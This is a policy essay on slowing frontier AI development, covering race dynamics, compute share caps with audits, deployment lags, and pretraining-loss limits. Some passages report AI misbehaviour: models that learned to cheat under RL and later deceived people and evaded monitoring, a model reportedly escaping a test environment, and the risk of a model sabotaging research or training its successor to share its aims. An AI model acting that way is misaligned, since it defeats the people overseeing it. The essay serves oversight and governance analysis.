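Companies have a reason to overestimate how much more careful they are than their rivals, and there is little evidence about the actual difference. In Gray Swan's tests for cheating, Anthropic's models did slightly worse than OpenAI's but far better than xAI's. Those tests measure how models behave, which is only part of how careful a company is, but they suggest that Anthropic would lose less by being overtaken by OpenAI than by xAI.

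The leading company also speeds up the companies behind it, as Amodei concedes. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* observes that most advances in one country quickly spread to the other or are stolen. The same is probably true between companies in one city. So if a careful company races to stay ahead, careless ones may have dangerous models sooner.

A company may not gain much speed by racing. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A company that worked more steadily might have avoided some of these setbacks and reached the same point at about the same time.

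### How rivals reacted in 2026

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic gave their rivals a brief chance to take advantage. The day after OpenAI explained its first pause, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the whole frontier looked "sort of paused". He compared it to a motor race under a yellow flag, when nobody may overtake, but noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement. Anthropic also paused some of its RL that summer, but it did so after its own incidents, so it may not have been following OpenAI.

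Meta publicly opposed slowing down. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's pause with a 6,500-word essay by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who wanted superintelligent AI to reach as many people as possible instead of staying with a few companies. Zuckerberg also argued that a policy delaying American releases by even a month could erode the country's lead, according to Captain Compliance's *AI Labs Want to Slow Risky Model Testing*. His arguments don't show that Meta sped up because OpenAI had paused.

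OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost many customers. About a week after it released Astra, it had so little spare compute that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Altman had told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies. A few days later, he publicly supported pacing. He accepted that it would have drawbacks but thought they were worth accepting to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (Bloomberg, 2026).

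The best example of an idea spreading is letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies, which slows nobody down. Anthropic promised to do this in September, and the White House accord later that month recommended similar steps for the whole industry. OpenAI called for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, but Amodei disclosed the six-week delay that same day, so OpenAI was probably not responding to it.

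The pauses are a weak test of the race argument. They lasted only weeks, while a rival would need months to plan and train a larger model. Several companies were also dealing with similar security failures, so they had their own reasons to slow down. A company that did speed up would have little reason to announce it.

### Restraint as a signal

Holding back alone may also make it easier to agree on a joint slowdown. Rivals learn more when a company gives up something valuable than when it signs a letter, which takes almost no sacrifice, because a company that was only pretending would be less willing to do that. Lifland would go much further than Anthropic has. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States and China negotiate, partly to show China that the United States is serious. Research would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race.

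Commenters on StanislavKrym's post disagreed about how much Anthropic was giving up. One asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one group of models and moved on to later training stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. RogerDearnaley pointed out that Anthropic had also moved many researchers from capability work to safety, which is harder to explain as part of a normal schedule. But if the delay sets dangerous capabilities back by only a few days, rivals have good reason to see it as a small sacrifice.

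Others also have to be able to check the signal. The AI Futures Project suggests that if all companies trusted the same outside risk assessments, they could slow down in small steps, each responding to what the others did. It warns that this would be fragile, since one company could restart the race by breaking away.

Publishing more information also carries a risk. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when none of them knows how capable anyone is, because a team that knows a rival is close behind takes more risks. But other researchers, cited by Jensen and colleagues, found that revealing capabilities usually reduces the risk, except in very hostile races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. A company could avoid part of the problem by keeping its models' capabilities secret while proving that it has slowed down.

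*How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports the opposite concern. Critics fear that if the largest companies agreed to slow down, this would strengthen the leaders just as others are trying to catch up. That could happen if the limits also applied to smaller companies. If they applied only to the leaders, smaller companies would have more time to catch up.

### The United States and China

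American companies often cite China as the reason they cannot slow down. Wang puts the American lead in models at six to nine months, and the AI Futures Project puts it at about four to eight. The gap in compute is much larger. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the US share of compute capacity at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of more than six to one. Wang's figure is about seven to one, and Parrack's is nine to one.

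Parrack argues that the United States can afford to slow down because its compute matters more than its few months' lead. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. Since doubling compute less than doubles progress, the American company's research would be about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally capable models. If China caught up during a pause and the American company then returned to full speed, after a year it would be almost 11 months ahead again (0.9 × 12), measured at China's pace. It could also match China's pace with a fraction of its compute and use the rest for safety and security.

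Compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. If China used half its compute for research and the United States used the same amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left over as China (8.5 / 0.5). It could then use several AI systems for defence for every one that China used to attack.

Parrack considers three objections:

- **China might pool its compute while the United States could not.** CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from a Washington think tank, makes a similar point: what matters is whether China can concentrate enough compute in at least one developer, not how much each country has in total. CSIS thinks China has enough chips to match the largest American training runs for now, but that this will become harder if frontier models need millions of chips by 2030. If three equal Chinese developers merged, Parrack's 3.5-fold advantage would shrink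 to about 1.2-fold.
- **Export controls might fail.** These are the American rules that restrict sales of advanced chips to China. According to Astral Codex Ten, allowing such sales could cut the American advantage to about two to one. If the gap between individual companies shrank in proportion, a leading American company would have less compute than its Chinese counterpart (3.5 × 2/9 = 0.8).
- **The United States might lose its lead by accident.** It could misjudge how close China was and speed up again too late.

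How much of its lead a developer gives up also depends on the size of the limit. Astral Codex Ten estimates that safety rules under discussion in the United States would add only 1% to 2% to the cost of training, reducing a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8-fold. Those rules mostly require testing and disclosure, whereas a tenfold cut in training compute would eliminate that advantage.

The AI Futures Project adds that slower progress at the American frontier would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse methods to steal. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. If the American lead is four to eight months, China would progress at a third to two thirds of its normal speed while catching up. The essay *America First* reaches a similar conclusion but calls it speculative, and notes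 that nobody has measured how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from American ones. Chinese researchers have also invented methods that American companies now use.

Theft weakens the race argument further. If Chinese spies can copy an American model soon after a company trains it, the United States gains little from training it early. A company that gives up two months of a six-month lead to secure its models could end up with a more useful lead of four months.

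### The case against giving up any lead

People who worry most about national security think a lost lead in AI could be permanent. Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril, makes this argument in Thiessen (2026), *The AI danger that matters most?*. During the Cold War, the United States could answer a Soviet lead in missiles by building more missiles. But better AI helps to build better AI, so a country that pulls ahead may improve faster, and the country behind might never catch up.

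If Brose is right, even someone who mainly fears losing control of AI has a reason not to slow down yet, because a country that keeps its lead can use it to slow down later, when each month of delay may be worth more. In a 2026 post about two possible futures, Anthropic similarly expects safety talks with China to have the best chance if the United States keeps its compute advantage. China's government has not endorsed a slowdown, and Chinese companies have safety problems too. According to Captain Compliance, security researchers reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had escaped from a closed test environment. If the United States stopped, it might lose its influence over AI without making anyone safer.

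Brose expects better AI to decide the race, while Parrack expects more compute to decide it. METR found that Anthropic's pace has about doubled since October 2025, probably mostly because of AI. As a rough estimate, then, a company with year-old AI tools might work at about half the speed, which would cancel the 1.9-fold advantage Parrack expects from compute. So the United States could probably recover from falling a few months behind, but perhaps not from falling a year behind. As AI takes over more of the research, even a lag of a few months could become too long to recover from.

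The value of a small lead is also unclear. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these.

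## Can a company cap the compute it spends on making models more capable?

A company that decides to slow down despite its rivals has to choose what to limit. According to Kaplan's figures, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP on single training runs would have allowed most of the Claude models of 2026. It would also let the company use its other machines to search for better methods. A compute share cap applies to all capability research, so it limits that search too, including the work of AI agents that help with it.

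Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that pacing works much better if it slows the search for better methods as well as delaying training runs, because unused methods otherwise build up into an overhang. Tadepalli also favours restricting research compute, arguing that its growth explains much of Anthropic's recent speed-up.

### How the proposal works

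Dean and Larsen published a detailed plan for a share cap through the AI Futures Project in November 2026. They released it quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they are not very confident in any single detail. The plan has five steps:

1. **Log every workload.** The company keeps a database of all its compute, measured in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). Each entry records who started the job, on which chips and when. Research jobs also need a record of their code and data, and if an AI agent started the job, the entry points to that agent.
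2. **Classify the workloads.** The company converts its different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent number of H100s. AI classifiers and human reviewers then decide which jobs count as capability work.
3. **Publish the totals.** Every two weeks, for example, the company reports how it divided its compute, how it arrived at the figures and how large the errors might be. It also describes perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capability work.
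4. **Have an outside auditor check the report.**
5. **Move compute away from capability research,** mainly to customers and safety work.

The random sample in the third step is a fairly good check on large errors. Projects that use more compute are more likely to be included in it. If a tenth of the compute under "other research" really went to capability work, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only 2% did, the chance would be 45%. Both probabilities hold only if the descriptions are honest.

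To encourage honesty, Dean and Larsen want companies to report the figures through a channel that carries penalties for false statements. They would start with the safety framework that large developers publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and later move to financial disclosures or a legally required report. They expect this to prompt a lot of internal checking, since a company's chief executive and board would want to be sure they weren't lying.

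### Sample figures and real ones

Dean and Larsen illustrate the plan with two sample disclosures. No company has reported these percentages:

| Use of compute | Sample without a cap | Sample with a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Research that does not improve capabilities | 4% | 11% |
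| Classifiers that detect misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The cap would limit the compute in the first two rows, lowering the capability share from 66% to 20%. Of the 46 percentage points this frees, 32 go to customers, seven to research and seven to classifiers.

Anthropic has published real figures, but they are shares of research compute, whereas a share cap applies to all compute. In the July week when safety took about 6% of the company's research compute, AI-driven research and development took about 12%, EconoTimes reports. In the first sample, research that does not improve capabilities takes 4 of the 68 points that go to research, or 5.9%, which is close to Anthropic's safety figure.

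About 73% of Anthropic's compute spending did not go to serving paying customers, and this figure is the best guide to capability research's share of all compute. If all of that 73% went to research, and 6% of the research spending was for safety, capability research accounted for about 69% of the total (0.73 × 0.94). The first sample is therefore plausible for a company like Anthropic, though the filing's figures are in dollars and the sample's are in chip time.

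The shift of compute towards customers could make a cap easier to afford. Anthropic's compute costs rose to 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). In the samples, customers' compute more than doubles. If the company could sell the extra compute at near current prices, it would earn more while doing less capability research, at least until rivals had better models to sell.

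### How long a 15% cap would delay AI

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this would "most likely" not be enough to prevent AI from taking over. They want governments to use the year to adopt a more lasting policy, such as the international agreement in Plan A.

A simple calculation gives a delay of about the same size. Lowering the capability share from 66% to 15% cuts it 4.4-fold. If the company's total compute quadruples every year, as You finds for Anthropic's compute spending, its research compute returns to the pre-cap amount after 13 months (log 4.4 / log 4 = 1.07 years) and remains 13 months behind where it would have been without the cap.

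The AI Futures Project has a more elaborate tool, the AI Futures Model, which it uses to project the effects of such policies. In a version for sudden cuts, a company becomes more capable by continuing to train, and better methods make each new FLOP worth more. A cut in research compute does damage twice, since the company has less compute to train with and also finds better methods more slowly. If the cut divides research compute by k, progress becomes N times slower, where

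N = (r × k^b)^(1/(1 + b))

- r is the factor by which the cut reduces research effort.
- b is how quickly better methods become harder to find as the company's methods improve.

If b is very large, new methods are so hard to find that progress depends on raw compute, and N is close to k. If b is close to zero, N is close to r. If b is 1 and research effort scales with compute to the power of 0.45, as in the earlier formula, a 4.4-fold cut reduces research effort by a factor of 1.95 and slows progress by a factor of 2.9 (√(1.95 × 4.4)). For a tenfold cut, simulations with the model give a median slowdown of about sixfold, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. These figures compare two companies whose compute has stopped growing. In practice, growth in total compute would gradually make up for the cut.

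The main weakness of a fixed percentage cap is that the capped compute can keep growing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models how fast AI learns to complete longer tasks, and assumes that compute for experiments drives the search for better methods. In this model, the growth rate of task length is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of task length. But a fixed percentage cap reduces research compute once and then lets it grow as fast as before, so the company falls behind by some months and then progresses at its old rate.

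A company whose total compute quadruples every year would have to limit its research compute to doubling each year to halve the growth rate permanently. Its cap on research's share of compute would therefore have to halve each year, from 15% to 7.5% and then to 3.75%. The 2025 paper acknowledges that its main assumption is contestable. That assumption rules out an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone, the danger that most worries supporters of a cap.

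A falling cap would also put more of the delay late in an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project would prefer to slow down then, because going too fast is more dangerous at that stage and AI can do more of the safety research. In August, the group noted that a cap set at a constant share of compute gains most of its extra time at fairly low capability levels.

### What counts as capability work

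A cap works only if people can agree on what it covers. Dean and Larsen include any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. That means running experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and using AI internally for any of these. They concede that they can't give a precise definition and that there are many edge cases.

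*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three requirements for a definition. First, cutting the work it covers must substantially slow AI progress. Second, this must still be true when companies change or relabel their activities to avoid the cap. Third, reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity, even if they disagree about how useful it is.

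The simplest definition that meets all three is to count all the compute an AI company uses. Westover and Sheffield reject it because a company needs some compute outside the cap to do more safety research, and because serving customers spreads both the power of AI and knowledge of what it can do. They therefore exempt compute used for outside customers, narrow safety work and narrow product development. They suggest dropping one or both of the last two exemptions if the rules prove too hard to apply.

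Several kinds of work are hard to place:

- **Safety research that also makes models better.** Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and more useful. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, this counts as capability work. A company close to its cap would then have a reason to neglect it, although it may be some of the most valuable safety work.
- **Customer use that the company learns from.** A conversation with a customer is ordinary service until the company trains on it. Dean and Larsen count the part that feeds back into training as capability work. In August, the AI Futures Project suggested a stricter rule under which companies would agree not to train on customer data at all.
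- **Internal use of AI.** The same coding agent may repair a billing system in the morning and training code in the afternoon, so the company has to classify each job by its purpose.

When it is unclear whether work counts as capability work, Westover and Sheffield would rather include harmless work than leave out real capability work. Including too much would mean losing some safety research or product work, but leaving out capability work would weaken the cap. Companies would have a reason to do the latter repeatedly, because they gain from labelling capability work as something else and gain nothing from the reverse. Westover and Sheffield also advise against worrying much about activities that use little compute, since these barely affect the total.

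A company has too many workloads for people to read them all, but AI can help sort them. To measure automation, Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. According to IT之家, Claude then investigated how much of each kind of task AI was doing, and a separate Claude model graded the results. Deciding whether a task makes models more capable is harder than deciding whether AI or a person did it. It is also awkward for a company to use its own model to judge whether it is keeping its promise, so an auditor would want to check the model's decisions with other tools.

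The AI Futures Project proposed a way around the definition problem in August. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research, and publish the results and most of the code from that research. A company that secretly used this compute to improve its models would pay for all of it but share the benefits with its rivals. However, safety researchers might avoid working with the company's best methods for fear of revealing them, which would make their results less relevant. The group would therefore start by requiring about 5% for safety research, allow some redactions, and raise the minimum if the arrangement worked.

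### What an auditor can verify

Lifland says an auditor has to confirm both that the company used its known machines as it reported and that it has no hidden machines doing research. The second part is difficult because a company can rent compute or have partners do work for it.

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic procedure is strong enough to verify a slowdown when a company has a lot to gain from cheating. They believe auditors could limit the error to about 6% with additional measures. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported using 15% might be using 21%. By the earlier formula, its search for better methods would go about 16% faster than at 15% (1.4^0.45 = 1.16), so the cap would still have most of its effect.

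How a cap can be checked depends largely on how well the auditor and the company get along. The AI Futures Project wants auditors to have access much like that of privileged employees, and thinks that interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough if the penalties were harsh. Rival countries could hardly rely on that much trust, so for a treaty they would want technical tools that can confirm what a data centre is doing without exposing its secrets. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, concludes that such tools are not ready to deploy. A company that invites auditors in can start without these tools.

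### Share caps and deployment lags

The main alternative is a deployment lag, which keeps a company's newest models out of AI research for a set time instead of limiting its compute. Lifland and Dean (2026, posting as elifland and romeo) compare the two in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. Their version of a lag would also allow a newer model that was no more capable than the older ones. A stricter rule, a "freeze", bars the company from using any model above a fixed capability level for research.

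A cap slows research immediately, whereas a lag has little effect while AI contributes little to research or improves slowly, and a large effect once each new model greatly speeds up the work. The table gives a company's research speed as a percentage of its speed with no rule. It assumes that better models are the only reason research is getting faster, and that the cap cuts the share of compute spent on making models more capable from 66% to 15%.

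| Rule | If better models double research speed every year | If they double it every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day lag | 97% | 92% |
| 90-day lag | 84% | 60% |
| 9-month lag | 59% | 21% |
| 15% share cap | 51% | 51% |

Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled in a year by METR's estimate, which is closer to the first column. In that column, a lag must last many months to slow research as much as the cap does. In the second column, the 9-month lag slows research much more than the cap. The AI Futures Project sees this as a political advantage, because people who doubt that AI will start improving itself rapidly can accept a lag while expecting to give up little.

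A lag still lets a company use all its compute for capability research and train models as large as it likes, as long as only older models do the AI's share of the work. A company under a cap has less compute for this research, but it can use its newest model to help develop the next one as soon as that model is trained.

In November, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argued for pacing AI development by blocking companies from using new models internally, rather than by moving compute to other uses. He mostly discussed this as part of a system based on risk assessments. The AI Futures Project's August paper gives a strong reason for restricting internal use: it delays the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its own aims. Capping the share of compute spent on making models more capable offers no such protection if the model is already untrustworthy when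 it starts work. Delaying internal use would probably also mean that the public got to use new models before they began doing research inside the company, giving outsiders time to discover problems.

In reply, elifland and romeo judge share caps to be about as good as lags and freezes, or slightly better, though they say they may well change their minds. Ideally, they would combine a cap with a lag to get the cap's immediate slowdown and the lag's longer-term benefits. If the effects in the first column multiplied, a 15% cap and a 9-month lag would together reduce research speed to about 30%. They think the policies are close enough in merit that people should push for whichever is clearly more feasible.

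Lifland doesn't think a lag would be easier to enforce than a cap, even though nobody would have to add up GPU-hours. An auditor would have to know that no hidden machines are running the forbidden model, and that research done with it elsewhere isn't getting back to the company. The auditor would also have to decide whether a given use of AI counts as AI research, which raises many of the same questions of definition as a cap. The AI Futures Project would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research from a lag, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to exploit.

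### Political support

Leicht calls share caps and similar rules "input limits" and thinks they are popular because they are easy to measure and to agree on. They also appeal to some people who dislike most AI regulation, since someone who wants more and better AI products can support spending less on research for the next model. Zuckerberg, who opposes slowing down releases, has suggested that Meta might move compute from research to serving users. Leicht sees a similar idea in remarks by the investor David Sacks, who doubts that AI will soon improve itself without limit.

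Leicht's main objection is that input limits seem fairly easy to game. He recommends combining them with safety standards that a company must meet before it continues, and with limits on how much progress it can make at a time. But he expects politicians to become alarmed by the speed of AI progress eventually. If nobody has prepared a good policy by then, he thinks they will choose a blunt one, such as closing a lab, banning new models, or making companies use all their compute for customers. A workable cap might therefore spare the industry a worse policy.

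The AI Futures Project's own plan includes the last of those blunt options as a temporary pause that a government could order with little preparation. The pause would prevent frontier training, but companies might generate training data in advance, and their engineers would keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently.

### What a company could do alone

A single company could log and classify its compute, publish the totals and hire an auditor without waiting for a law or for a rival to do the same. Anthropic has published figures for one week, and the outside evaluators it plans to bring in would monitor measurements of this kind. To follow Dean and Larsen's plan, it would still have to report regularly, include the share of all compute that goes to capability research, and have someone check the classification.

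A company can also adopt a lag alone, as Anthropic did with its 14-day rule. According to the calculation in the table, that rule reduces research speed by only about 3% if better models double the speed every year.

A 15% cap would be much harder to adopt alone, because an equally large rival without a cap would find better methods about 1.9 times as fast. Dean and Larsen hope that verified disclosures would make it easier for companies to slow down together, since each could trust another's claim to have slowed down. Until then, a company could choose a milder cap. If it lowered its capability share from 66% to 50%, it would find better methods about 12% more slowly. The 16 points it freed would be enough to raise the share for other research in the first sample from 4% to 20%.

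## Would a limit on measured capability work better than a limit on compute?

A company under a compute share cap can still find better methods, though more slowly, and use them to build stronger models with the same compute. It could instead promise not to build a model above a certain level of ability, however little compute the model takes. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed such a limit in November 2026, with pretraining loss as the main measure. Unlike a FLOP limit, a limit on loss accounts for better pretraining methods, but it doesn't account for gains from reinforcement learning (RL), which was behind much of the progress of 2024 and 2025. Tests of finished models cover both, but they are getting harder to design.

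### Pachocki's proposal

Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is an average over many small predictions. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example of showing a model the words "I really like" and looking up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", the word that comes next. Researchers do this for every token in a text, take the natural logarithm of each probability p, and average the results with the sign reversed:

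loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

OpenAI measures loss on some of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

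Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a typical probability of about 50%, but does not know what they will be. In that range, he also expects today's alignment checks to work less well and models to recognise more often that they are being tested. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it, then set further limits in the same way. "We must establish a stopping point," he told MIT Technology Review, as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

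Unlike a FLOP cap, a limit on measured capability does not weaken as methods improve. If a company needs 10²⁶ FLOP to reach the limit today and its methods improve sixfold a year, it will need only 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP next year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after, but it will still have to stop at the same level of capability. This is true whether people or AI find the better methods, which matters if AI takes over most of the research.

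Pachocki's essay acknowledges four problems, which Larsen and colleagues list in their analysis for the AI Futures Project:

- It is hard to compare loss between companies.
- A loss figure does not show what a model can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.
- Loss leaves out any progress made after pretraining.
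- Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, so researchers cannot tell how close they are to it.

Larsen and colleagues worry mainly about progress after pretraining. They think a third party could easily build a shared test set. It is harder to choose when to stop without knowing what a loss figure implies or how low loss can go, but they consider it clear that developers should slow down now.

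### Why OpenAI's loss fell so fast in 2026

With the proposal, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same test set. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

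The most worrying explanation for the break in the curve is that AI has started to speed up pretraining research, as METR believes it has sped up research at Anthropic. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum post, offers a more ordinary explanation. It argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of spare compute to train larger models. The break comes at about the same time as a model called Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as bringing together two years of research. The post treats this as the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. If it is correct, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the accumulated research.

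The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but thinks it possible, since OpenAI admits that its test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for that. Ord also pointed out that recent models train more heavily on code, which would improve their scores on a test made of code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence against this explanation, since it studied 19 models that anyone can download and got much the same results from code as from web pages.

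A limit on loss would not have slowed recent frontier progress, because capability has risen with little change in loss. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Yet frontier progress roughly doubled in speed during 2024, and *nostalgebraist's Shortform* shows that this speedup came from OpenAI's models, which then overtook everyone else's.

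In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend, but the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the two measures diverged because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A reasoning model can work on a problem over thousands of tokens, whereas loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time. METR published the hypothesis in a note that had less review than its usual reports.

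### GPT-4o and o3

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki on 4 December and published Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. Anthropic measures loss on its own code, so readers can compare how steeply the two curves fall but not their levels. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees serious drawbacks in using it as a limit.

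His clearest evidence is a set of OpenAI models that have similar losses and very different abilities. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of o3's gain over GPT-4o. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

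The scores come from Anthropic's version of the ECI, which relies mostly on the company's private benchmarks. The reference page *Epoch AI* warns that these scores are not directly comparable with the public index. On the public index, the best models gain about 16.6 points a year. If the two scales are similar, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 represent about 16 months of progress at the frontier.

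Ivanov's study estimates more generally how much progress a loss limit would miss. It covers reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicts each model's ECI score from its release date and the loss of its pretrained base model. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models gained 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that progress (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) came without any improvement in loss.

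Ivanov is unsure whether this result also holds for the leading companies. If it does, a loss limit could at most halve the pace of progress, leaving a company with six months' progress a year. In the earlier example, a freeze on the size of training runs left it with about seven. The loss limit's advantage over the freeze is bigger when pretraining methods improve faster. Even halving the pace may be too optimistic, because companies that could no longer improve their pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

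### Would companies turn to riskier training?

Kaplan also worries about that extra effort. If a limit covers only pretraining, companies will do more RL, which "may be a more dangerous path". RL rewards a model for its results, including results it gets by cheating. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) connects this to Anthropic research from November 2025, in which models that had learned to cheat at programming tasks later deceived people and avoided monitoring in situations they had never trained on. Anthropic's 2026 experiment with flawed RL environments had a similar result.

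How much more RL a limit on pretraining would cause is uncertain. Companies already have strong reasons to do as much RL as is useful. But a company at its limit would have researchers and machines with less to do, and RL would be the obvious use for them. The effect would depend heavily on the quality of the training tasks, which a company might check less carefully if it were hurrying to make up for lost pretraining.

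This is a strong argument against limiting loss alone. Pachocki suggested limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", which could include a measure of RL, though he did not specify one. Larsen and colleagues also doubt that a limit on pretraining alone would work for long. They think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for a company to build a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. Such an AI could probably build smarter systems despite the limit.

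### Comparing and manipulating loss

Raw loss figures are misleading because companies split text into tokens differently. As Davidmanheim points out, Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. In a made-up example, two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. One splits the passage into 130 tokens, for an average loss of 0.92 per token, and the other splits it into 170, for an average of 0.71. If a rule banned models with an average loss below 0.75, only the second model would break it.

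The simplest correction is to divide the total by the number of characters, which is the same for both. OpenAI employees quickly replied that an adjustment would not be hard. Companies would also need to use the same text, which none of their models could have seen before. Ivanov measured loss only on material that had appeared after every model's training data ended, and that approach would work here too. An auditor could collect new text in the same way before each test.

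It is harder to stop a company from making its model's loss look worse than it is. Confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the better perplexity is not always the more accurate one. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It would have an infinite loss on any text containing a Z, but could still be extremely capable. In a milder version, a model gives one token in every thousand a probability of only 10⁻³⁰. This adds 0.07 to its average loss (0.001 × 69), so a model with a loss of 0.70 would appear to have a loss of 0.77.

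An auditor who could read the training code and data would notice anything this crude. The auditor could also train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. People could honestly disagree about some cases, such as a company starting to train its models to predict several tokens at once. Davidmanheim still thinks a pretrained model's loss is harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures.

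### What Kaplan and the AI Futures Project would prefer

Kaplan wants companies to use several measures together. According to oaoage, these would cover a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The aim is to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and these measures relate to that danger much more directly than loss does. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others, and Kaplan also proposes that outside evaluators work inside the companies.

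They are also harder to measure precisely. METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its assumptions, and a company near a limit would prefer the lower estimates. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in a METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to test. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, noted in a call for proposals that promises tied to capabilities depend on accurate tests, and thought that testing was not on track to become accurate enough. A limit on ECI scores could fail because the strongest models had all reached the top of the benchmarks.

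The AI Futures Project thinks a loss limit "would be good, but less good than other pacing proposals". Larsen and colleagues assessed a simple version, in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They would support this version if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because it would slow development and give companies a first standard to improve on. They would much prefer a version that also restricted research into new pretraining methods, which companies could otherwise save up and use all at once later.

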